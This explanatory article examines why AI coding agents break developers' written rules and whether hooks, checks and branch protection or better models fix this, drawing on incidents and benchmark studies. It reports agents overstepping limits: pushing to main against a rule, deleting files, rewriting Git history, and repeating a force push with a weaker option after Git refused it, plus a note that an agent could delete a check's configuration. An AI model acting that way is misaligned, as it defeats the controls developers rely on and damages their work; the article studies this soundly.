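# Can tooling alone fix instruction-following failures in AI coding agents, or does the cause lie in the model?

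## What the dispute is about

An AI coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, often without human input. Developers who use these agents write rules for them, such as which tests to run before saving work, which folders to leave alone and which actions need a person's approval. The agents often follow these rules but sometimes break them, and developers disagree about how to fix this. Some build tooling around the model, such as scripts that block forbidden actions, programs that store the rules and repeat them to the model, and logs of what the agent did. Others see tooling as a workaround for a fault in the model that only better training can remove.

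### The parts of a coding agent

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything in the agent except the model. The vendor builds part of the harness, and users add an outer part for their own project. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

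The model only produces text. At each step the harness sends it a body of text called the context, which is the model's only input. The model outputs either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A developer who cannot retrain the model can therefore steer the agent only by changing the context or by changing how the harness handles the model's requests.

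The context contains several kinds of text. The system prompt is the set of instructions, mostly the vendor's, that the harness sends before the conversation on every request. A context file is a file of project rules that the harness loads into the context. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and can now also read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use. A memory manager stores rules or lessons between sessions and puts them back into the context. Claude Code's built-in memory manager keeps notes that the model writes from the user's corrections. The context has a size limit, so to continue a long session the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary.

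A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as before a tool call or at the end of a turn. Some hooks only add text to the context, and others can block the action. A session log records a session's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code writes this log to a file on the developer's machine.

### One rule, five cases

An instruction-following failure occurs when a model acts against a clear, applicable instruction in its context. Four other situations look the same to an observer.

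A developer might give a coding agent the rule "never push directly to main". In Git, the common system for tracking versions of code, main is usually the branch that holds the official version of a project, and to push is to send one's changes to the shared copy. A team with this rule wants changes to arrive by pull request, a proposal that colleagues or automated tests can examine before anyone merges it. The agent might push to main anyway, even though the developer has written the rule down.

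Perhaps the rule never reached the context. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes therefore stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md, including the rule about main. Or the developer may have given the rule only in conversation, and compaction dropped it. If a CLAUDE.md seems to have no effect, Anthropic advises users to start by listing the files that loaded.

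The rule may instead have been ambiguous, since "directly" can be read loosely. An agent that opens a pull request and merges it a second later, without anyone reviewing it, has arguably followed the wording. Karakun (2026), a developer's first-hand account of accidents with Claude Code, contains a more precise version: changes must reach the default branch through a pull request, and the agent must ask before merging unless a standing rule allows it to merge on its own.

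The third possibility is that two instructions conflicted. In *Curser ignored a rule*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, Ellie described having a rule against committing or pushing without permission. The agent drew up a plan that included a commit-and-push step Ellie had not asked for. Ellie told it to build the plan, and it broke the rule. Mohit, who answered the post, said the agent had loaded and acknowledged the rule but had put finishing the task first because the plan and the rule gave conflicting signals. The agent may be more at fault than this explanation suggests, since it wrote the offending step itself, and approving a long plan is not obviously the permission that the rule required. If Ellie had typed "push to main" into the task, the conflict would have been plain, and the instructions would have been at fault.

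An agent can also break a rule through lack of skill. The developer in Karakun had asked Claude for a script to clean up a configuration file. When Claude tried to test the script, the unit test imported it, which ran the whole script and pushed a broken configuration file to the main branches of two real repositories. The developer had not forbidden such pushes at the time. If the rule had existed, Claude would have broken it without choosing to push, and a greater willingness to obey would not have prevented that.

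Later in the same incident, Claude tried to undo the damage with an explicit command to push to main, which deleted every file on both branches. (Claude later restored them.) The deletion was another lapse of skill, but the decision to push belongs in a different class. It would have been a failure to follow instructions if Claude had been told not to push. Because a single incident can include both kinds of failure, each act has to be classified separately.

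The same developer later produced a real instruction-following failure. With a pull-request rule in place, Claude put a routine change on a separate branch, as the rule required. The developer then staged an emergency in which the live service was down, a bad commit on main had broken the build, and the team could not work. In some runs Claude read the rule, decided that the emergency justified an exception, and pushed its repair straight to main. Although the repair was correct each time, these runs count as failures because the rule was in the context and covered the case, the request for a quick fix did not require a push to main, and Claude was able to comply in other runs.

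The first three cases call for changes to the instructions or to how they load. The fourth calls for a more capable model or a safer place to run tests. The two camps disagree about the fifth.

### What counts as a fix

Compliance means that the agent does what an instruction says without anything forcing it to. An enforced result is an outcome that meets a rule because a check blocked the outcomes that did not. (A check is a test outside the model that reports whether an action or a piece of code meets a rule.)

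Many code-hosting services offer branch protection, a setting that makes the server refuse direct pushes to a chosen branch. If the developer in the staged emergency had turned it on, the server would have refused Claude's push and main would have stayed unchanged. The setting would have enforced the rule without making Claude any more likely to follow it.

In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, Glenn Gillen makes nearly the same distinction. He calls it adherence when a model follows the instructions it has, and conformance when code meets the rule, whoever wrote it. Conformance is slightly broader than an enforced result, since it also covers code that meets the rule by luck or because the agent complied. Gillen argues that a developer cannot see adherence. Evidence that an agent kept to the rules has to come from a separate check rather than the agent's closing summary.

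Much of the dispute is over whether "fix" means preventing a bad outcome or getting the agent to follow instructions. A developer who worries about the state of main can turn on branch protection and consider the problem fixed. But a developer who wants to leave an agent alone overnight with a large task needs it to meet dozens of expectations that no server setting covers, and branch protection enforces only one rule.

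Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where instructions are vague or conflicting. It recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. The July 2026 version of the documentation includes a sample CLAUDE.md for companies to install on all their developers' machines, and one of its two lines is "Never push directly to main." On the same page, Anthropic says to block commands in a separate settings file, which the harness enforces, so copying only the sample text would not prevent those pushes.

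Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) more bluntly calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. It says Claude will follow the instruction most of the time, but can fail under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading hostile text planted in a file. Both camps can quote this passage, because Anthropic recommends tooling on the grounds that the model does not reliably follow instructions.

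### The argument for tooling

Kyle (2026), in *Skill Issue*, states the tooling side's view with little hedging. After a year of watching agents ignore instructions and run dangerous commands, Kyle and colleagues at the company HumanLayer kept concluding that "it's not a model problem. It's a configuration problem." Kyle lists "We just need better instruction-following" among the reactions they had learned to distrust. Kyle grants that models will improve, but expects people to then give them bigger and harder problems, on which they will fail in new and unexpected ways. On this view, waiting for the next model is never worthwhile.

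Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Developers can write the rules that matter as checks. "Never push directly to main" becomes a test of which branch a push is aimed at. A rule that one part of a program must not use another becomes an automatic scan of the program's import statements, which is Gillen's worked example.
2. A check runs every time, whatever the model does. Anthropic recommends hooks for this reason: the action does not wait on the model's choice. The verdict does not depend on the author either. Gillen points out that a deterministic check treats code from this year's model, from a rival vendor's model and from a colleague who never opened the context file in the same way.
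3. The agent can repair what a check reports. A developer can make the check a gate, so that a failure stops the agent from going on, and can have the harness return the failure message to the agent for another attempt, up to a set limit. Gillen calls this a repair loop. Böckeler suggests writing error messages that include instructions for the correction.
4. Checks cost less than the failures they prevent. Many checks take seconds of computing time. A missed failure takes a reviewer's time, or worse: one of the pushes in Karakun set off a deployment to a live website, and the site stayed up only because the emptied repository would not build.

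If all four hold, a developer can get results that meet the rules from a model that does not reliably follow them, without having to determine why it doesn't.

The premise that a check runs every time is more secure than the premise about repair. It is close to true by construction, provided the check runs where the action happens. A hook that reads only the text of each command would have let the accidental push in Karakun through, because the command started a Python program and the push happened inside it. The premise about repair is weaker because a failure message is more text in the context, and the agent has to act on it as intended. Repair therefore depends partly on the same compliance whose absence caused the problem. If the repair fails, the gate still blocks the action, but the work doesn't get done.

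### The argument that the cause lies in the model

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. Under the same harness, compliance changes with the model. If a developer keeps the context file, the tools and the task fixed, swaps the model, and sees a different rate of broken rules, then the model accounts for at least the difference. Gillen, who argues for checks, accepts this and writes that adherence "belongs to the model, not your codebase".
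2. Tools that only supply text depend on the compliance they exist to secure. A context file, a memory manager and a hook that adds a reminder all end in the same place, as words in the context. They can cure forgetting. They cannot make a model act on a rule that it has already read and set aside.
3. Many rules have no reliable check. Böckeler, who favours building harnesses, concedes that neither automatic tests nor reviews by a second model reliably catch misunderstood instructions, wrong diagnoses or unnecessary features. If nobody specified clearly what they wanted, no check can tell whether they got it.
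4. Blocked failures give way to others. In a later session that Karakun describes, Claude tried to overwrite a branch using an option that makes Git refuse if the shared copy might have changed. Git refused. Claude did not look into the reason and at once repeated the push with the plain force option, which skips that protection. It did no harm that time, since the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit. Gillen warns of a similar gap: an import check will not stop an agent with access to the command line from deleting the check's configuration file.

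The conclusion is that tooling limits some failures and shifts others elsewhere, but the model keeps the disposition that produces them until training removes it. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running agents lends this view some support. It treats every component of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. These assumptions become outdated as models improve, so some of today's tooling may not be needed for long. The post still describes keeping the components that helped on tasks at the limit of the model's ability.

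Each argument can be sound, because each addresses a different question. Compliance varies with the model, so the model contributes to the failures. This doesn't establish how much the harness contributes, since compliance may also vary with the harness when the model stays the same. Even if the cause is in the model, the remedy may still belong in the tooling, because a developer cannot retrain Claude but can turn on branch protection in a few minutes.

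The two sides disagree on two points. The first is what share of the important rules a developer can express as checks. Conceding the remaining rules weakens the case for tooling only a little if they are mostly matters of taste, but a great deal if they include "build what I asked for". The second is whether an agent corrects its work after a check blocks an action or looks for another way to do the same thing.

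## How often coding agents break written rules

Coding agents follow most of the individual rules that developers write for them, but in tasks with many rules they usually break at least one. Researchers have measured this using code that agents left in public repositories, sessions in which developers objected to an agent's actions, and test tasks with a checklist of rules. For widely used agents and leading models, the share of rules followed ranges from about half to 86%, and much of that spread comes from how each team measured compliance.

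### Rules in public repositories

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the rules in context files with the changes that agents then made. They collected 621 versions of context files from projects that use GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, and matched each to the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while it was in force. This gave 6,541 commits in 268 repositories.

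Checking thousands of rules by hand was impractical, so small language models did most of the checking. One model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and sorted them by three criteria. The file had to state the instruction explicitly, the instruction had to describe a concrete action, and the action had to leave evidence in the changed files. "Run the linter" fails the last criterion because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a tool that scans code for likely mistakes.

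A second model then wrote ten scripts for each remaining rule, along with ten pairs of invented commits, each pair with one commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The team accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of them. They then ran each script on the commits that changed the kind of file the rule covered. For half of the rules with a script, there were no such commits.

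| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also describes a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also leaves evidence in the files | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Has at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8% of its relevant commits, but they followed most rules either every time or never. They followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

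Small samples explain part of this split between rules that are always followed and rules that are never followed. The median rule had three relevant commits, and about a quarter of the rules had just one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five commits, 86.2% were still always or never followed. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following each rule in each commit, that would be true of fewer than 9% of rules with five commits. Agents seem to adopt some of a project's rules and ignore others, so a developer who sees an agent follow one rule learns little about whether it will follow another.

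Errors in the scripts could produce some of the same pattern. One member of the team compared 94 accepted scripts with the rules behind them and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested the right thing. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. Such a script fails almost every commit, so its rule ends up among those counted as never followed. The scripts also checked whole files rather than just the changes, so a violation that a person wrote years ago could count against the agent each time it edited that file.

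Other errors make the agents look more compliant than they are. Most of the accepted scripts (62.3%) return a pass when they find nothing to examine. It is also unclear what the agents would have done without the rule, since an agent may name its variables in the required style by default. Voria and colleagues call their figure for broken rules a lower bound, but they concede that they cannot quantify the net effect of errors in both directions. It is safer to conclude that agents consistently ignore some rules than to rely on the figure of 37.3%.

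Among the categories with at least 50 rules, agents did best on building and running the project (69.9%) and on code details (63.6%). They did worse on testing (49.2%) and worst on development process (34.0%), which includes commit messages and branches. Only the gap between code details and testing remained when the team dropped rules with few commits.

Copilot's average compliance rate was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code also held up. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the different kinds of rules in each product's context files, so it doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules. The context files come from a collection published in 2025, and most of the models that wrote the commits are probably more than a year old.

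These figures also bear on the first premise of the argument for tooling, that developers can write the rules that matter as checks. Of the 8,726 explicit instructions that described a concrete action, 47% got an accepted script. If 71.3% of those scripts tested the right thing, about a third of the instructions got a valid check. Security rules got scripts less often than average, and even among those that leave evidence in the files, fewer than half got one.

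A developer could probably do better than this. A small model wrote the scripts without human help, and the scripts could examine only the results of the work. A hook can also check the commands that an agent runs, so it could easily detect whether the agent had run the linter. However, the sorting model overcounted the rules that leave evidence in the files. A person who checked a sample put the share at about 28% of genuine instructions rather than 44%.

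### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Some took place in code editors such as Cursor and others in terminals, mostly with Claude Code. The team looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that shows when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model, GPT-5.4, found the episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

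Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, making this the most common complaint. One agent turned a minimal database change (allowing empty values in a single column) into a full migration workflow. Others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

The 38.33% is the share of complaints that involve broken constraints, so it doesn't measure how often agents break them. If breaking constraints were the only mistake agents made, the figure would be 100%, however rarely they did it. The sample also leaves out mistakes that developers put up with or fixed themselves without complaining.

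In most episodes (90.50%), the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

GPT-5.4 also assigned causes to the episodes, most often instruction-following failure (36.49%). This label covers cases in which the agent clearly received an instruction and broke it, and no more specific cause fits. The cause was unclear from the log in another 26.85% of episodes. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions accounted for 15.36%, and context loss, in which the agent failed to carry forward something from earlier in the session, for only 4.30%. Among the episodes with a violated constraint, GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% to instruction-following failure.

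This seems to be strong evidence that the fault lies in the model, but the labels are not very reliable. In a sample of 100, the cause GPT-5.4 assigned matched the two experts' agreed verdict 72% of the time, and the experts had agreed with each other only 65% of the time when working separately. Chat logs also show what developers instructed, but not necessarily whether compaction later removed those instructions from the context, so some episodes labelled as instruction-following failures may really be losses of context. Even so, context loss would have to be many times more common than the labels suggest for restoring lost instructions to prevent most broken constraints.

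From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes of misalignment per user turn fell, while the share of those episodes that involved a violated constraint rose. The rising share alone does not show that agents broke rules more often, because violations per turn equal episodes per turn multiplied by that share. If episodes become half as common, the share has to more than double before violations per turn increase.

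Violations made up a larger share of episodes in terminals (49.49%) than in editors (32.26%), but they occurred less often per user turn. Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 user turns and editor sessions had 13.2, which works out to roughly 2.5 violations per 100 turns in terminals and 4.3 in editors.

Tang and colleagues don't report a trend for violations per turn, but that rate probably fell too. Their fitted line for all misalignment drops by about 12 episodes per 100 turns over the fifteen months, almost as much as the average rate in editors, though some of that drop may come from the growing number of terminal sessions. Violations made up a rising share of misalignment because other faults, such as faulty code and wrong diagnoses, declined faster. One explanation they offer is that training may reward working code, which tests can measure, more than keeping to a developer's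 constraints.

### Many rules at once

A developer with a long context file wants the agent to follow every rule in it, which is much harder than following any one rule. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Agents attempt each of its 217 tasks in one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo or Droid). The instructions come from several places at once, including the system prompt, user messages, context files, stored memory and tool descriptions. Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no items, with a median of 34, and three language models judge from the session record whether the agent satisfied each item.

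The eight models tested satisfied between 79.75% and 85.64% of the items, but they satisfied every item in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures.

Some drop is inevitable. If an agent follows each of *k* rules with probability *p*, and the rules are independent, it follows all of them with probability *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. For 34 rules at 85% each:

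0.85³⁴ ≈ 0.004

That is 0.4% of tasks. To get through 90% of tasks without breaking a rule, the agent would need to follow each rule 99.7% of the time.

If Claude Opus 4.5's failures were independent, its 85.64% success rate on individual items would leave about 0.5% of tasks with no failures. The measured share was 28.11%, more than fifty times higher. The failures therefore cluster in some tasks. In tasks with at least one failure, the agent failed about a fifth of the items on average, or nearly seven out of 34.

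A mix of easy and hard rules within each task cannot explain the gap. For a given average compliance rate, the chance of following every rule is highest when all the rules are equally easy, so a mix would push the prediction below 0.5%. Shorter checklists could explain part of the gap, because Ding and colleagues leave out items that never came into play, such as a rule about commit messages in a session without a commit. But independent failures would produce a rate of 28% only if a typical task had as few as about eight items in play.

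One mistake may cause several items to fail at once. In an extreme case from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), about 27% of DeepSeek's responses lacked the tags that should have marked off the answer. The scoring program then scored the model's reasoning as well, and the constraints tended to fail together. The checklists in OctoBench also contain a few near-duplicates. Alternatively, some tasks may be harder throughout. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

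Two later benchmarks show weaker clustering. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in sessions of about seven turns, with about 13 rules to satisfy at each turn. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has 358 tasks built from real GitHub issues, with an average of about eight individual rules per task. It also includes items that test whether the agent satisfied rules jointly, in the right order or by priority.

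| Benchmark | Best model | Rules | Each rule followed | All followed, if independent | All followed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 per task | 85.6% | 0.5% | 28.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 13 per turn | 80.4% | 6% | 12.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per task | 70.1% | 6% | 19.0% |

(The 19.0% also requires the agent to pass the added items, so the rate for the individual rules alone is at least that high.)

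On these tests, the best models break at least one rule in roughly seven to nine cases out of ten. Many of these lapses are minor, but the scoring is all-or-nothing, so a missing line in the final report counts as much as a change that breaks other people's programs.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents were least likely to follow rules about reporting on their work (41.0% of the time) and about workflow (50.1%). They did better on rules about dependencies (72.4%) and about how much of the code to change (66.6%). This resembles the pattern in public repositories, where agents did worse on testing than on details of the code, and the agreement is more persuasive because the studies used very different methods. The pattern is a problem for tooling because rules about process also leave the least evidence in the finished files.

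Coding agents follow written rules less reliably as sessions get longer. Wen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 followed 82.4% of the rules in the first two turns and 76.2% in turns nine and ten. Over the same span, the share of turns in which it followed every rule fell from 19.0% to 2.3%. Compliance declined in all 11 models, but less for rules in context files than for rules the user gave in conversation. Ding and colleagues saw a similar decline in most models but not in Claude Opus 4.5.

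Four models also got another attempt at the task after being told which items they had failed, which is close to a repair loop. The share of tasks with every item satisfied rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. But the best result after feedback was 45.60%, so even with an exact list of its mistakes, the best model still failed at least one item in more than half the tasks.

### Why the rates differ

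In the table above, Claude Opus 4.8 has a lower score per rule than the older Claude Opus 4.5, almost certainly because the tests differ rather than because the models got worse.

Voria and colleagues used whatever rules developers had written, including some that an agent would probably follow without being told. Ding and colleagues built some tasks around rules that agents were known to break, and paired those rules with requests that would push the agent towards breaking them. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write rules for each task, based on the kinds of constraints that developers impose.

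The studies also count different things as failures. Suppose a context file tells the agent to run the tests before every commit, and the agent skips them, but the code is fine. Voria and colleagues would record nothing, because the files would look the same either way. Tang and colleagues would count a failure only if the developer noticed and objected. A benchmark that examines the whole session would count it every time.

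Conflicting instructions also make it harder to measure how often agents break rules. In a separate set of tasks with deliberate contradictions, Ding and colleagues found that models followed the user's request over the context file in 66.7% to 95.7% of cases, depending on the model. Users would often want this, but Voria and colleagues could not see users' requests and would have counted it as a broken rule. Zhu and colleagues count a low-priority rule as failed even when the agent was right to break it to follow a more important one.

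Some counts also include violations of rules that never entered the agent's context. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents given no reminders committed 242 of 248 violations without opening the policy file.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. MiniMax (2026), a company that helped build OctoBench and has its own models in the rankings, announced a whole-task rate of 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the OctoBench paper reports 28.11%.

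### Models of late 2026

There is little evidence on the latest models. In a small test in October 2026, described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a one-page rules file and compared coding agents' work with and without it. The agents included Claude Code on Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex on GPT-6.1 Sol.

One part of the test tempted three of the agents with options such as a forbidden route into a service or a destructive shortcut. They tried to take such an option in 2 of 45 steps with the file and 3 of 45 without it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. These low rates are weak evidence that the agents obey the file, because they almost never misbehaved without it either.

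The file sharply lowered one agent's score on ordinary coding tasks, where two of the file's rules accidentally conflicted. One rule required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The other required agents to do exactly what the task specified, which did not include the keys. Three agents followed the task. Codex added the keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

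Dhuri wrote those tests to favor the task over the written rules. Codex's mistake, if it was one, was following a rule too faithfully. On a checklist containing only the rule about idempotency keys, Codex would have passed and the other three agents would have failed. Dhuri ran each combination only once, so Codex might interpret the rules differently on another run.

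## Where a failure starts: the instruction, the harness or the model

A session log covers only one combination of rule, harness and model, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but not whether another wording, harness or model would have changed the result. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to assign causes to real sessions, and those causes are therefore informed guesses. Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence.

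### Two meanings of "root cause"

People who argue about why an agent broke a rule may mean different things by "root cause". Some mean a factor that would remove the failure if it were changed. Others mean a factor that the person affected can change. Suppose an agent keeps skipping a rule, but would follow it if the developer reworded it or the vendor retrained the model. The wording and the model are both causes in the first sense, but for the developer, only the wording is a cause in the second.

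An experiment can only test for causes in the first sense. It does so by holding two of the three factors (the instruction, the harness and the model) fixed and varying the third. If the rate of broken rules changes, the varied factor makes a difference. The tasks also have to stay the same, and each combination needs many runs, because an agent may follow a rule in one run and break it in the next even when nothing has changed.

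The test may find more than one cause. If a failure occurs only when the wording is awkward and the model handles it badly, changing either the wording or the model removes the failure.

### One rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied both the wording and the model. They took 86 benchmark tasks from ten repositories that already had a context file, and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or modified. A script can easily check for the comment, and adding it is so simple that lack of skill can't explain its absence.

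The team wrote the rule in four ways:

- The direct order began "Add the comment".
- The order with a reason also explained that an audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched.
- The conditional began "If you add or modify a Python function".
- The prohibition began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

They ran each wording three times per task on four combinations of harness and model. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or modified had the comment.

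| Harness and model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Only the wording changes within a row, and the two Claude Code rows differ only in the model. With the prohibition, Sonnet 5 complied in 17.3% of sessions. Switching to Opus 5 raised that to 70.7%, while giving Sonnet 5 the direct order instead raised it to 71.6%. Making both changes raised it to 78.0%. Either change alone produced most of the improvement, so these results don't identify one of them as the root cause. A developer who has to use Sonnet 5 can get nearly all of the benefit by rewriting that one sentence as a direct order.

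How much the model matters also depends on the wording of the instruction. Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 by 6.4 percentage points with the direct order and by 53.4 with the prohibition. A team that tested only the direct order would have concluded that the two models follow instructions about equally well.

The effects of particular wordings are less certain, because Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one sentence of each kind. The conditional did worse than the direct order and the order with a reason in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. The prohibition also did poorly, but it used "Never... without", a double negative that requires an action, so its result is weak evidence about ordinary prohibitions such as "never push directly to main". On Opus 5, the gap between the prohibition and the direct order was small enough to be chance. Adding a reason made almost no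 difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's.

The two open models complied far less often, but the experiment can't show why. They ran only on qwen-code, and the Claude models ran only on Claude Code, so the harness and the model changed together. The open models may be worse at following such rules, qwen-code may present the context file less effectively, or the combination may be the cause. Running Opus 5 on qwen-code, or gpt-oss-120b on Claude Code, would have helped separate these explanations. The difference between the two open models is easier to interpret because they shared a harness. When the rule came with a reason, gpt-oss-120b complied in 20.4% of sessions and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 0.8%.

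### The shape of the context file

Developers often suspect that agents miss rules because the context file is too long or badly organized. McMillan (2026) tested this in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Tsuchida and colleagues cite the study as finding that length, position, structure and conflicting rules do not change compliance, but McMillan's own conclusions are more limited.

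The study used 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript codebases. The rule again required a marker comment, this time with a reason attached, and McMillan scored each of 16,050 functions separately. Without a context file, the agents wrote the marker in none of 1,669 functions, so agents in the other sessions wrote it because of the rule. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions for each version of the files.

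| Feature | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of context files | one, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Conflicting rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

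None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Since a real effect can escape detection, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favored "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for conflict, but gave no such support to "no effect" for position or number of files.

The experiment had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point effect from any of the four features. For a 10-point effect, the chance was 99% for position and conflict, 82% for the number of files and 70% for length. McMillan says the results rule out effects of position and number of files above about 6 points, which seems too strong. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the data fit anything from no effect to a drop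 of almost 12 points.

These results also apply only to fairly short files and one very simple rule. The conflicting rule banned most comments inside functions but did not mention the marker, and a more direct contradiction might have had an effect. McMillan did not vary the wording. The result on length also does not mean that developers can add rules freely, because the study checked whether the agent followed one rule, not all of them.

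The task mattered more than the shape of the file. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics dashboard but only 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. The tasks differ in too many other ways to show what made the sidebar harder.

Compliance also changed within sessions. On average, the odds that the agent marked a function fell by 5.6% with each function it wrote. The decline was steep on one of the three longer tasks, gentler on another and absent overall on the third. McMillan noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

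In about two thirds of the sessions with a context file, the agent left at least one function unmarked. Its first omission in those sessions typically came at the fourth function, but it still marked 55.0% of the functions after that, so it had not simply lost the rule. The model, the harness and the wording stayed the same throughout, so the agent's inconsistency must be due to the particular function, the text that had built up in the context, or chance.

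### Obeying the wrong rule

Sometimes an agent goes wrong by following an outdated instruction. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with outdated context files. In one, the file specified `print` for status messages, although all the existing code used `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Of their choices between the file's convention and the existing code's, 90.1% matched the file and 4.2% matched the code.

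Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal context file telling agents to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code. The models, harnesses, tasks and outdated files were unchanged, so the instructions were a cause of the mismatched code, and adding one sentence nearly eliminated it.

A more obedient model would not have helped. Without the extra sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

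Xu and Wu's explanation involves both the harness and the model. The harness delivers the context file as an instruction, but the code reaches the model only as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text in a file or web page can't take control of them. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed only the instructions. Testing it would require changing how the harness delivers the file or how the model ranks its inputs.

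It is harder to say which agents complied in Dhuri's test. One rule in the 278-word file called for idempotency keys, and Codex lost about a third of its score because it added them. The other three agents followed the tasks instead, and their scores barely changed.

That rule covered any operation that could be retried, with payment calls as an example. For ambiguous cases, the instruction in the file was to "choose the strictest reading consistent with the task. Do not invent scope." The phrase "strictest reading" could justify what Codex did, while "consistent with the task" and "Do not invent scope" could justify what the others did.

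Overall, the approach of the three agents that followed the tasks is easier to defend. Five of the six repositories where Codex lost points did not deal with payments, and adding a requirement there looks like inventing scope. Codex's approach is easier to defend in the sixth, which did deal with payments, the example given in the rule. Dhuri considers Codex's reading defensible and says the rule could be better written.

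The four agents differed in both model and harness, so the test can't show which of the two led Codex to interpret the rules as it did. The rules file was also a cause, since Codex passed every hidden test when Dhuri replaced the rules with a neutral text of about the same length. A gate in the same study blocked every forbidden request that reached it, with or without the rules file.

### The vendor's prompt against the user's file

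Some conflicts come from text the user did not write. In *plan mode*, Claude Code drafts a plan before it changes any code. The user chrispicht reported in *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start* that plan mode had overridden a rule in CLAUDE.md. The rule required all plan files to be kept in a folder inside the repository and banned the folder `~/.claude/plans/`. The plan-mode prompt suggested a file in the banned folder, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the plan there.

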